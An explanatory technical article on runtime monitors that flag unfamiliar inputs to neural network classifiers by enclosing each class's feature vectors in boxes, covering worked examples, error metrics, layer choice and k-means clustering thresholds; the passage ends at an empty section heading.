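# Monitoring neural networks with boxes, zonotopes and convex hulls around each class's features

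## What these monitors do and where they come from

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, for example photographs of road signs into 43 types or scans of handwritten digits into the ten digits. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn the sorting rule from training data, a large set of correctly labeled inputs. A runtime monitor is a second, much simpler program that runs alongside the trained network. It reads some of the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer and raises a warning when they are unlike those the training data produced. One family of monitors draws simple shapes, usually boxes, around the numbers from the training data and tests whether each new input's numbers fall inside.

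### Why a classifier always has an answer

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes another list, typically by forming weighted sums and then applying a simple function to each sum. A very common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each number in a layer's output is the value of one neuron. The list that an input produces at a chosen layer is its feature vector there, so a layer of 40 neurons maps each input to a point in a 40-dimensional space.

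The last layer has one neuron per class. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, write the network's decision among $C$ classes as

$$\mathrm{dec}(x)=\operatorname{argmax}_{i\in\{1,\dots,C\}} v_i ,$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_C$ are the values of the last layer for input $x$. In words, the predicted class is the one whose neuron has the largest value. Some entry in a list is always the largest, so a network with ten classes returns one of the ten for any input whatever, plain noise included, and the formula has no room for "none of these". Cheng and colleagues give the example of a scooter that a network labels as a car. An input unlike the training data, such as one from a class that the training data lacked, is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, the paper that introduced the box monitor,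 use the word "novelty" for an input of an unknown class.

The simplest remedy is to reject weak predictions. The standard softmax formula converts the last layer's values into positive numbers that add up to one, and a monitor can reject any prediction whose largest number is below a threshold. But ordinary training does not ensure that this number is low for unfamiliar inputs. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and plotted the softmax values for 1,000 images of each known class and 1,000 images of a fourth class. Because the three values add up to one, each image is a point in a triangle. The known images lay mostly at the corners or along the edges, where one or two classes have all the probability, and the images of the fourth class tended to lie there too.

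### The assumption behind the method

Box monitors read feature vectors from one or more layers close to the output. Henzinger and colleagues explicitly assume that these vectors are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes.

For the classes in the training data there is decent evidence. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and drew several kinds of its feature vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points neighbours. The points formed compact, separate groups that matched the class labels. (t-SNE pictures often make groups look tidier than they are in the original space, so this is a good sign and not a measurement.)

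A monitor also needs inputs of unknown classes to land away from the known groups, or at least away from the group of whichever class the network assigns them to. Yahiaoui and colleagues call a version of this the key hypothesis of all detectors that work by distance in feature space. Training gives no direct reason to expect it, since training pushes the known classes apart from each other without using any unknown ones. Only experiments can show whether it holds, and the answer depends a good deal on how closely the unknown inputs resemble the known ones.

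### Building the monitor and running it

Construction happens once, after training, and leaves the network unchanged. For each class, one runs the network on the training inputs of that class, keeps the inputs that it classifies correctly, and records their feature vectors at the monitored layer. A clustering algorithm then splits the recorded vectors into groups of near neighbours, because a single class often occupies several separate regions. Last, one encloses each group in a shape. For a group $G$ in a layer of $d$ neurons, the box is

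$$B(G)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}\Big[\min_{v\in G} v_j,\ \max_{v\in G} v_j\Big],$$

that is, the lowest and the highest value of each neuron over the group. It takes $2d$ numbers to store, however many training inputs went into it. Other enclosing shapes, such as octagons, zonotopes and convex hulls, can follow the data more closely, at a higher price.

At runtime the network classifies the new input, and the monitor takes the feature vector from the same computation. The monitor then checks whether the vector lies in at least one shape, using only the shapes of the predicted class. If it does, the prediction stands. Otherwise, the user gets a warning instead of the prediction. A vector lies in a box only if every neuron value falls within its interval, so one out-of-range value in a layer of hundreds is enough to put the vector outside. Acceptance means that the network's values were within the usual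 range, which does not prove the prediction right.

### A network with two hidden neurons

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate all this on a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons, and two classes:

$$v_1=\max(0,\,-0.2x_1+0.8x_2),\qquad v_2=\max(0,\,0.3x_1+0.6x_2),$$

$$o_1=1.1v_1+0.2v_2,\qquad o_2=0.1v_1+0.8v_2 .$$

The monitored layer is the hidden layer, so the feature vector is $(v_1,v_2)$. The network predicts class one when $o_1$ is larger than $o_2$. For example, the training input $(0.5, 0.6)$ gives $v_1=-0.1+0.48=0.38$ and $v_2=0.15+0.36=0.51$. The outputs are $o_1=0.52$ and $o_2=0.446$, so the network correctly predicts class one.

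The training data contain four inputs of class one, with feature vectors (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The five inputs of class two give (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.39). With a single cluster per class, the lowest and highest values yield the boxes

$$B_1=[0.3,\,0.52]\times[0.45,\,0.51],\qquad B_2=[0,\,0.04]\times[0.27,\,0.39].$$

We now consider three new inputs. The first two come from Henzinger and colleagues' slides on the work, and the third follows from the same weights.

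| New input | Feature vector | Outputs $o_1$, $o_2$ | Predicted class | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.51) | 0.652, 0.458 | one | accept: inside $B_1$ |
| (0.2, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.24) | 0.268, 0.212 | one | reject: outside $B_1$ |
| (0.625, 0.535) | (0.303, 0.5085) | 0.435, 0.437 | two | reject: outside $B_2$ |

The first input barely passes, because 0.51 is exactly the upper bound for the second neuron and a box includes its border. The second input fails on both neurons.

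The third input's feature vector lies inside the box of class one, but the monitor rejects it because the network predicts class two, whose box extends only to 0.04 on the first neuron. Rearranging the two output formulas shows that the network chooses class two whenever $v_1<0.6\,v_2$, and this region includes a thin sliver at one corner of $B_1$. A monitor that pooled the boxes of all classes would accept the input and miss the conflict between the predicted class and the feature vector. Checking only the predicted class's box also helps with inputs from unknown classes. If an image of an unknown digit falls inside the box for "3", the monitor accepts it only when the network also classifies it as a 3.

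### From program analysis to neurons

The box comes from static program analysis, which works out facts about a program without running it, and is about four decades older than its use on neural networks. Patrick Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, dates the idea to the summer of 1973. Radhia Cousot had heard Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct by inventing invariants, which are statements that hold whenever execution reaches a given point. She thought of having the machine calculate them instead, starting with intervals.

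*Static determination of dynamic properties of programs* (Cousot and Cousot, 1976) presented a way to analyse programs using intervals. Cousot's example is a loop that sets $i=1$ and adds one as long as $i<m$. The analysis keeps an interval for $i$ rather than following it through every value. The interval grows from $[1,1]$ to $[1,2]$ to $[1,3]$, and then, to avoid continuing indefinitely, the analysis raises the unstable upper bound to the largest integer the machine can hold. A further pass applies the loop's test and lowers the bound, which gives the exact conclusion that $i=m$ when the loop ends. With several variables, one interval for each makes a box. The verification literature calls a family of such sets an abstract domain, and intervals are among the simplest.

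Monitors use the same shapes as program analysis, but without the guarantee that the shape contains every value a variable can take. A monitor's interval spans only the values that the training data produced, so an ordinary new input may produce a value outside it.

A year before the box monitor, Cheng and colleagues built a monitor that kept only one bit per neuron, 1 if its value was positive and 0 if not. For each class, they stored the on/off patterns of all correctly classified training images, plus every pattern that differed from one of these in at most $\gamma$ neurons. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, their network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. With $\gamma=0$ the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and 10.7% of the flagged ones were misclassified. With $\gamma=2$ it flagged only 0.6%, of which 31.66% were misclassified. These figures imply that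 the monitor caught about two thirds of the network's errors with $\gamma=0$ and about a sixth with $\gamma=2$.

An on/off monitor keeps only one bit per neuron, which discards a lot of information. In the two-neuron example, all four vectors of class one have the pattern (1, 1), but so do two of the five vectors of class two and the rejected point (0.2, 0.24), so an on/off monitor would have accepted that point. Henzinger and colleagues replaced the bit with an interval of actual values, which also meant the method no longer depended on ReLU. Their preprint dates from 2019, and the paper appeared at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020. Boxes have since spread beyond image classifiers. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) describes the same method of clustering features and enclosing each cluster in a box for language models, where it filters out questions that lie outside their fine-tuning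 material.

### Counting the errors

A monitor raises a false alarm when it rejects an input it should accept, and it misses when it accepts an input it should reject. Larger shapes give fewer false alarms and more misses. The inputs a monitor should reject depend on the test. Henzinger and colleagues train a network on some of a dataset's classes, then test it on images from all of them. The network necessarily mislabels every image from a left-out class. They want the monitor to reject these images, along with any images from known classes that the network mislabels.

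A plain box monitor gives a yes-or-no answer, so it has a single pair of error rates. Other detectors compute an anomaly score and let the user choose the threshold. For a box, the score might be the number of neuron values outside their intervals. Two measures are commonly used to evaluate such scores.

AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution input. Random guessing achieves 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein count ties as half in *In or Out?* (2023). This matters here because all inputs inside a box tie with an exceedance count of zero.

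As defined in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. If the detector accepts 19 of 20 in-distribution images and 3 of 10 OOD images at that threshold, its FPR95 is 30%.

The false positive rate (FPR) means different things in different papers. Henzinger and colleagues call a rejection positive, so their false positives are false alarms, whereas Liang and colleagues call in-distribution inputs positive, so their false positives are unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts. Some papers also reverse FPR95 and report the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

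The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. On CIFAR-10, with strange images from unrelated collections such as house numbers and textures, the exceedance count of Yahiaoui and colleagues reaches an AUROC of 94.5%, which sounds close to solved. But its FPR95 is 20.0%, an error on one in five of either the strange images or the familiar ones (they do not say which group they treat as positive). When the network knows the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and the strange images are similar small photographs of other things, the same score falls to an AUROC of 77.5%, with an FPR95 of 60.7%. The largest softmax value, the crude remedy from the start, does better on that test, with 80.3% and 54.8%.

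## Choosing which neuron values to record

Building a box monitor requires choosing which training inputs to use and which neurons to read. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, a tutorial on monitors for image-recognition networks, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) note that the published methods mostly don't specify which layer to monitor or how to treat misclassified inputs.

### Training inputs that the network gets wrong

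Henzinger and colleagues record a training input only if the network classifies it correctly. They don't consider this crucial for detecting unknown classes, but it reduced the number of misses in their experiments, probably because a box stretches to include its most extreme member. If the network mistakes a badly written 7 for a 1, the image's feature vector will often lie between those of typical 7s and typical 1s. Adding it to either class extends that class's box into the gap, where images of unknown classes may also land.

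Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest also leaving out inputs that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence. A box monitor never rejects an input that was used to build its boxes, but it may reject one that was left out. Leaving out difficult but legitimate examples therefore makes later false alarms on similar inputs more likely.

Recording misclassified inputs as well makes sense when the box serves as an assumption in a proof. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a monitor with one box around the feature vectors of the whole dataset, including the misclassified inputs, plus a small margin. A verification tool then tries to prove that no vector in the box leads to an unsafe output, and at runtime the monitor checks that each new vector is in the box. If the misclassified inputs were dropped, the proof might not cover them.

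### A second set of boxes for the mistakes

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, argue that discarding misclassified inputs wastes information. For each class, they collect a correct set of feature vectors from training inputs of that class that the network recognised, and an incorrect set from inputs of other classes that the network wrongly assigned to that class. They cluster each set and draw a box around each cluster.

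At runtime the monitor tests the new vector against both kinds of box for the predicted class, and there are three possible verdicts:

- accept, if the vector lies in a correct box and in no incorrect box;
- uncertain, if it lies in a correct box and also in an incorrect box;
- reject, if it lies in no correct box.

A vector that lies only in an incorrect box gets the same verdict as a vector in no box, so the incorrect boxes never cause a rejection. They only turn some inputs that an ordinary box monitor would accept into uncertain ones.

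Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. The values in their example follow from

$$v_1=0.8x_1+0.2x_2,\qquad v_2=0.6x_1+0.4x_2,$$

$$o_1=0.9v_1+0.1v_2,\qquad o_2=0.1v_1+0.9v_2 .$$

Subtracting the outputs gives $o_1-o_2=0.16(x_1-x_2)$, so the network predicts class 1 exactly when $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$. It predicts class 1 for six of the eight training inputs and is wrong about two of them.

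| Training input | True class | Feature vector $(v_1,v_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 1 | (0.08, 0.06) |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 1 | (0.18, 0.16) |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 1 | (0.70, 0.60) |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 1 | (0.80, 0.70) |
| (0.3, 0.25) | 2 | (0.29, 0.28) |
| (0.4, 0.35) | 2 | (0.39, 0.38) |

Clustering splits the four correct vectors into two pairs and keeps the two incorrect ones together. Class 1 thus has three boxes, two correct and one incorrect:

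$$A_1=[0.08,0.18]\times[0.06,0.16],\qquad A_2=[0.70,0.80]\times[0.60,0.70],$$

$$E=[0.29,0.39]\times[0.28,0.38].$$

(The bounds that Wu and colleagues print differ slightly, because they took them from the output layer and one value has a misprint. The verdicts are the same.)

These boxes don't overlap, so the monitor can only accept or reject. They would overlap if the clustering had left the four correct vectors in one group, because that group's box would be $[0.08,0.80]\times[0.06,0.70]$, which contains all of $E$. The table shows the verdicts in both cases for three new inputs that the network assigns to class 1. The first two inputs come from Wu and colleagues.

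| New input | Feature vector | With $A_1$, $A_2$ and $E$ | With one large correct box and $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0.1) | (0.14, 0.13) | accept | accept |
| (0.6, 0.5) | (0.58, 0.56) | reject | accept |
| (0.35, 0.3) | (0.34, 0.33) | reject | uncertain |

Many uncertain verdicts can mean that the boxes are too coarse, as in the last column, or that the network separates the classes badly, so that right and wrong predictions produce nearly the same feature vectors. Wu and colleagues advise splitting the clusters more finely to find out which. If the uncertain verdicts go away, the boxes were too coarse. On MNIST, the number of uncertain verdicts was mostly zero from the start or fell to zero after splitting, and they take this as a sign that the network separates the digits well.

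This test has a loophole, which the paper acknowledges. With enough splitting, each cluster holds a single vector, the boxes shrink to points, and the overlap disappears for almost any network. The other verdicts therefore need checking too. If finer clusters catch more bad inputs only by rejecting more good ones, either the network mixes the two or boxes are the wrong shape for separating them.

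A bigger weakness, I would guess for most uses, is how few mistakes there are to learn from.

The MNIST network classified 99.76% of the 60,000 training images correctly. Its 144 mistakes average about 14 per class, which is not many for estimating where a network's errors fall. Held-out images would supply more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the networks of Henzinger and colleagues classified 99% of the training images correctly but only 71% to 95% of the test images, depending on the number of classes.

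*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) also uses the network's mistakes, but groups them by true class instead of predicted class. Its incorrect set for the digit 3 holds the 3s that the network failed to recognise, whereas Wu and colleagues collect the other digits that the network called a 3. A monitor at runtime has access to the predicted class but not the true one, and the error it has to catch is another digit misread as a 3, so Wu and colleagues' grouping seems the better fit. SENA uses the mistakes to limit how far a new vector may lie from typical correct ones, rather than to draw boxes.

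Ferreira and colleagues compared SENA with the 2019 box monitor, which uses only correctly classified inputs, in 16 tests with images from datasets not used to train the network. They scored the monitors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that flags every wrong prediction and no others, and about 0 for one that flags at random. Each monitor scored higher in eight tests. The monitors differ in many ways besides their use of misclassified inputs, so the tie doesn't show whether those inputs help, but it gives no sign of a large gain.

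### Before or after the ReLU

Henzinger and colleagues record a layer's output, which in a ReLU network means the values after the ReLU. Yahiaoui and colleagues record the values before the ReLU. This choice can change a verdict. In the two-neuron network of Henzinger and colleagues, for example, the first hidden neuron ranges from 0 to 0.04 after the ReLU over the five training inputs of class two, but from −0.08 to 0.04 before it.

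For the new input (1, 0), the first neuron's weighted sum is −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the second neuron's value is 0.3. The network predicts class two. A monitor that records values after the ReLU accepts the input because (0, 0.3) lies inside that class's box, but one that records them before the ReLU rejects it because −0.2 is well below the lowest training value of −0.08. Recording the earlier values requires no extra computation, since the network already computes them.

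One can also leave out some neurons. Henzinger and colleagues monitor every neuron in a layer, though they remark that usually only some of them matter for a given class. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a method that keeps, for each class, only the neurons whose values before the ReLU are always positive or always negative. The method sets the bounds to exclude values from wrong predictions and raises an alarm when too many neurons have values outside their bounds.

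### One monitor per layer, or one for all layers

There are two ways to monitor several layers. One is to build a separate monitor for each layer and accept an input only if every monitor accepts it. The other is to join the layers' feature vectors end to end and build a single monitor for the combined vector.

If every class has only one box, separate monitors and a joined monitor accept the same inputs, because a joined vector lies in its box exactly when each part lies in its own box. The methods can differ when a class is split into clusters, each with its own box. Suppose half of a class's training images fall in cluster P at one layer and cluster R at the next, while the other half fall in Q and then S. Separate monitors accept a new input that falls in P and then S, because each cluster contains training images. A joined monitor with the clusters P–R and Q–S rejects it, because no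 training image fell in both P and S.

Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the joined monitor is more precise for this reason, but they chose separate monitors. They argue that dependencies between layers matter less because networks are hierarchical. They also note that joining makes the vectors much longer, which hurts clustering in particular because, in very many dimensions, distances between points become less informative and groups of near neighbours are hard to find.

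Yahiaoui and colleagues join the layers but avoid the problem by clustering on a shorter list of features and then building the boxes on the long one. This makes the main objection to joining much weaker.

If each layer has its own monitor and an input is accepted only when every monitor accepts it, monitoring an extra layer can only add rejections. It can therefore reduce misses but cannot reduce false alarms.

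### Which layers work best

The usual advice is to monitor layers near the output. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that in early layers, two inputs lie close together when their raw pixels are similar, which is weak evidence that they show the same object. In late layers, inputs lie close together when the network treats them alike in its decision.

The evidence on which late layers to use is mixed. Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the ten MNIST digits and tried monitoring every combination of the last three hidden layers. Monitoring more layers produced more warnings, and most of the additional ones were correct. The last hidden layer was good enough alone when the network had been trained on many of the digits, but no single layer matched the combination when it had been trained on only a few. A plausible reason is that a network trained to distinguish only two or three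 digits can discard most of the information in an image, leaving little in its last layer to distinguish a new digit.

Ferreira and colleagues monitor only the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, and cite Henzinger and colleagues to support the claim that it is the most informative. That claim holds only for the tests with many known digits.

Wu and colleagues compared the last four layers, including the output layer. They built 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve clustering thresholds, and tested them on 10,000 images from MNIST and 10,000 from Fashion-MNIST. They measured precision, the share of rejections that were justified, and recall, the share of bad inputs that the monitor rejected. An uncertain verdict on a bad input counts against recall. The output layer was best in most cases. But when they repeated the experiment with a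 network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the fourth layer from the end did better than the last three in most cases. They conclude that there is not yet a general law for predicting the best layer.

The two groups' MNIST results don't really contradict each other, because Henzinger and colleagues left the output layer out of their comparison and used other digits as unknown inputs, which are much harder to tell from the known digits than shirts and shoes are.

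A monitor at the output layer is also closely related to the softmax check. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a softmax threshold $\alpha$ is itself a box, with the range $[\alpha,1]$ for the predicted class and no bounds for the other classes. A full box at the output layer bounds the other classes too.

Yahiaoui and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. They started with the penultimate layer and added convolutional layers one at a time, working backwards through the network. A convolutional layer applies small filters across the image, and the researchers reduced each filter's results to three numbers. They scored each input by its exceedance count. The "far" test images come from the unrelated collections, and the "near" ones are similar small photographs. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

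| Monitored layers | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.52 | 90.04 | 83.48 | 79.62 |
| Plus 1 convolutional | 92.94 | 90.25 | 84.74 | 77.73 |
| Plus 2 (their default) | 94.47 | 90.67 | 88.03 | 77.45 |
| Plus 3 | 95.24 | 90.75 | 90.01 | 77.05 |
| Plus 4 | 95.45 | 90.68 | 89.91 | 76.21 |

On far images the added layers help a lot, by up to 6.5 points on CIFAR-100. On near images they make almost no difference for CIFAR-10, where the changes are about as large as the variation between runs, and they make results worse for CIFAR-100. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to the earlier layers responding to edges, colours and textures. These features distinguish a house number from a photograph of an animal, but two small photographs of different animals share most of them, so the earlier layers add mostly noise.

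The scoring probably makes this worse, because every value outside its interval counts the same and each convolutional layer adds three values per filter. A few out-of-range values in the penultimate layer can therefore easily have little effect on the score.

The default of monitoring two convolutional layers is a compromise. Three layers do better than two in three of the four columns and are only 0.4 points worse in the fourth. For the larger ImageNet collections, the monitor uses one convolutional layer. On transformers, a newer type of image network, it uses only the output of the last block.

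Results for other kinds of detector are similarly mixed. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that several intermediate layers of ResNet18, a convolutional network, were consistently better than the final outputs for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The first layers looked promising when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones. But the best layer depended on the type of unfamiliar input, and the study found no simple rule for choosing it.

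In *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues examined seven kinds of image network, most of them transformers, and found that a single intermediate layer rarely beat the final one. Averaging the scores from three to six well-chosen layers helped most in CLIP, a network that learns from pairs of images and captions. It hardly changed the results for transformers trained on class labels, which are closer to the classifiers usually monitored with boxes.

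The best set of layers also varied between datasets, so Meza De la Jara and colleagues select it automatically by choosing the combination whose scores on familiar images are most concentrated. For one version of CLIP, this reduced the average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%, but on one of the four test collections, a set of scenes, FPR95 rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. Their rule needs no unfamiliar images, so one could try it on box monitors too.

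For now, the penultimate layer is the sensible starting point. Earlier layers are worth adding when the main concern is images very different from the training images, but the CIFAR-100 results are a reason to leave them out when the concern is new classes that resemble the training classes.

### Reducing a convolutional layer to a few numbers per channel

A fully connected layer gives one value per neuron, and a monitor can build a box directly from these values. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a channel, which is a grid with one value for every position in the image. A layer with 64 channels, each a 32 by 32 grid, has 65,536 values.

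Giving each value its own interval is a poor choice because there are many values and because they depend on where objects appear in the image. If a cat is further left in a photograph, the large values in the grid are further left too. When the training images show cats in all positions, nearly every interval is wide and rules out very little, but when they show cats mostly in the centre, a cat in the corner causes a false alarm.

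Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore describe each channel by three numbers that ignore position. Let $A_c[h,w]$ be the value of channel $c$ at row $h$ and column $w$ before the ReLU, on a grid of $H$ rows and $W$ columns. They record the share of active positions, the minimum and the maximum:

$$f_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W}\mathbb{1}\big(A_c[h,w]>0\big),\qquad m_c=\min_{h,w}A_c[h,w],\qquad M_c=\max_{h,w}A_c[h,w].$$

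The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For example, take a channel with the grid

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1.2&0.4&-0.3\\-0.5&2.0&0.7\\-0.9&-0.1&-0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Three of the nine values are positive, so $f_c=1/3$, with $m_c=-1.2$ and $M_c=2.0$. Rearranging the nine values doesn't change any of these three numbers, so the monitor can't detect an image with familiar parts in an impossible arrangement unless a deeper layer responds to the arrangement.

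The vector that goes into the box joins these numbers for all channels to the penultimate layer's values $z$. For one convolutional layer it is

$$\phi(x)=\left[f,\ \frac{m}{\lVert m\rVert_2+\varepsilon},\ \frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert_2+\varepsilon},\ \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert_2+\varepsilon}\right],$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the length of a vector and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Further layers add their own $f$, $m$ and $M$. The shares need no scaling, since they already lie between 0 and 1.

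Dividing a feature vector by its length keeps the proportions between channels and discards the overall size, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). This makes the monitor less sensitive to changes that scale all values together, but it also hides unfamiliar inputs that differ from the training data mainly in the size of their values.

In many convolutional networks, each value in the penultimate layer is the average of one channel. *DAVIS* (2026) argues that averaging discards the channel's peak and spread, both of which help to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. For example, on a grid of 16 positions, a single 8 among zeros has the same average as sixteen values of 0.5. Its detector therefore records each channel's maximum, or its average together with its standard deviation.

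*COMBOOD* (2026) compresses a layer much further. One of its two feature sets contains only the largest and smallest values before each activation layer, taken over all channels together. On familiar data, these extremes cluster around a single peak, which makes outliers easy to spot.

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested their three statistics separately and together. They write that the combination "consistently yields the most robust performance across datasets", but their AUROC figures support only a weaker claim.

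| Values in the box | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer | 92.52 | 90.04 | 83.48 | 79.62 |
| Minimum per channel | 94.27 | 90.54 | 86.44 | 77.92 |
| Maximum per channel | 93.29 | 89.72 | 87.50 | 75.83 |
| Share of active positions | 95.83 | 90.15 | 87.18 | 72.06 |
| All combined | 94.47 | 90.67 | 88.03 | 77.45 |

The combination is best in two of the four columns, but only by 0.1 and 0.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. In the other two, the share of active positions beats it by 1.4 points on the far images for CIFAR-10, and the penultimate layer beats it by 2.2 points on the near images for CIFAR-100.

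The reason to combine the statistics is that the combination does not do badly in any column. The share of active positions is the best choice in the first column but by far the worst in the last. The combination averages 87.7% over the four columns, and no single statistic does better. The minimum per channel comes close at 87.3% and needs far fewer values.

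## Clustering each class and setting the threshold

After recording a class's feature vectors, one has to decide how many boxes to draw around them. A single box usually includes a lot of space that contains no training data. Splitting the class into clusters, each with its own box, removes much of that space, but with too many clusters the boxes become so small that ordinary new inputs fall outside them.

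### The empty space inside a single box

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the five vectors (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (0.2, 0.8), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). One box around all five is $[0.1,1.0]\times[0.2,1.0]$, which has area 0.72. The vectors lie near its left and lower edges, and the upper right is empty. A new vector at (0.8, 0.8) is inside the box, although the nearest training vector is 0.54 away, more than half the width of the box.

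The first three vectors have small values on the first neuron, and the last two have small values on the second. A box around each group gives

$$[0.1,0.2]\times[0.5,1.0]\qquad\text{and}\qquad[0.6,1.0]\times[0.2,0.3],$$

with areas of 0.05 and 0.04. Together they take up an eighth of the large box, and the point (0.8, 0.8) is in neither.

A single box around a whole class wastes more of its volume as the number of neurons grows. Suppose a class forms two clusters, and the box around each spans half of the large box's range on every neuron. Each small box then takes up a quarter of the large one's volume with two neurons, but less than a trillionth with 40. Empty space does harm only if unfamiliar inputs land in it, but nobody knows beforehand where they will land, so it makes sense to leave out regions that no training input reached.

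Splitting a class into clusters keeps every training vector inside a box, since each cluster's box contains all its vectors. But the monitor can wrongly flag new inputs of the class that fall between the clusters. Henzinger and colleagues treat clustering as optional but found that it can improve precision substantially.

### k-means and the stopping rule

Both groups use k-means, a clustering algorithm that needs the number of clusters $k$ in advance. It starts with $k$ centres, often at random positions, then repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, until the assignments no longer change. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) uses k-means for a related kind of network analysis, in which the centre of each cluster stands for all its members. A box monitor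 instead discards the centre and keeps the smallest and largest value of each feature in the cluster.

Since the right $k$ is unknown, Henzinger and colleagues start with one cluster and add more until the improvement becomes too small. They measure the quality of a clustering by its inertia, the sum of squared distances between the vectors and the centres of their clusters:

$$\mathrm{inertia}(k)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{v\in G_j}\lVert v-\mu_j\rVert^2 ,$$

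where $G_j$ is the $j$-th cluster and $\mu_j$ its mean. The search stops at $k$ clusters as soon as

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{inertia}(k+1)}{\mathrm{inertia}(k)}<\tau .$$

The left side is the relative gain from one more cluster, and $\tau$ is the clustering threshold. Here is the rule at work on invented inertias of 100, 60, 45 and 42:

| Clusters | Inertia | Relative gain from one more |
|---|---|---|
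| 1 | 100 | 1 − 60/100 = 0.40 |
| 2 | 60 | 1 − 45/60 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 45 | 1 − 42/45 ≈ 0.067 |
| 4 | 42 | |

With $\tau=0.07$, the first two gains meet the threshold and the third does not, so the search stops at three clusters. With $\tau=0.3$, it stops at two, because the second gain is only 0.25. Any threshold between 0.07 and 0.25 gives the same three clusters, but at 0.06 the search continues to a fourth. The monitor can therefore stay the same over a wide range of $\tau$ and change with a small step outside it.

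The number of training vectors strongly affects the result. For the five vectors above, the best clusterings into one to five clusters have inertias of 1.072, 0.218, 0.110, 0.025 and 0, so the gains are 0.80, 0.496, 0.77 and 1. The second gain is below 0.5, so $\tau=0.5$ stops at the two clusters shown earlier. With $\tau=0.07$, the search continues to five clusters of one vector each. When there are only a few vectors, every split removes a large part of the inertia, so a threshold that works for thousands of vectors produces far too many clusters.

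The width of the layer also matters, but in the other direction. If vectors fill a $d$-dimensional cube evenly, cutting the cube in half along one side lowers the inertia by a fraction of $0.75/d$, which is 0.375 for two neurons and about 0.019 for 40. Real feature vectors don't fill a cube evenly, but the calculation shows why the same $\tau$ can split a class many times at a narrow layer and hardly at all at a wide one.

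Inertia also depends mostly on the neurons with the widest ranges. If one neuron ranges from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 0.1, k-means will split the class almost entirely by the first. A box gives each neuron its own interval, and a narrow interval can reject an input just as well as a wide one, so a clustering with low inertia may not have the tightest boxes.

### Too few clusters and too many

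At $\tau=1$, the search stops at one cluster unless two clusters would reduce the inertia to zero. With one cluster, the monitor has a single large box containing a lot of empty space, so it tends to miss unfamiliar inputs.

At $\tau=0$, no gain is too small, so the search continues until every vector has its own cluster. Each box is then a single point that accepts only an exact copy of its vector. The monitor therefore rejects practically everything except the training data, including every unfamiliar input.

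Clusters of a few vectors are nearly as bad. If a cluster has two vectors and a third input comes from the same source, the third value on any one neuron has a one in three chance of falling between the other two. The box accepts the input only if this happens on every neuron, and for ten independent neurons the chance is about 1 in 59,000. Neurons in a real network are not independent, which raises the chance, but a box still needs a fair number of vectors before its range is a useful guide to where the next input will fall.

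Wu and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting, where the monitor fits the particular training examples instead of what they have in common. They also point out that more clusters mean more boxes to check at runtime.

### Clustering coverage

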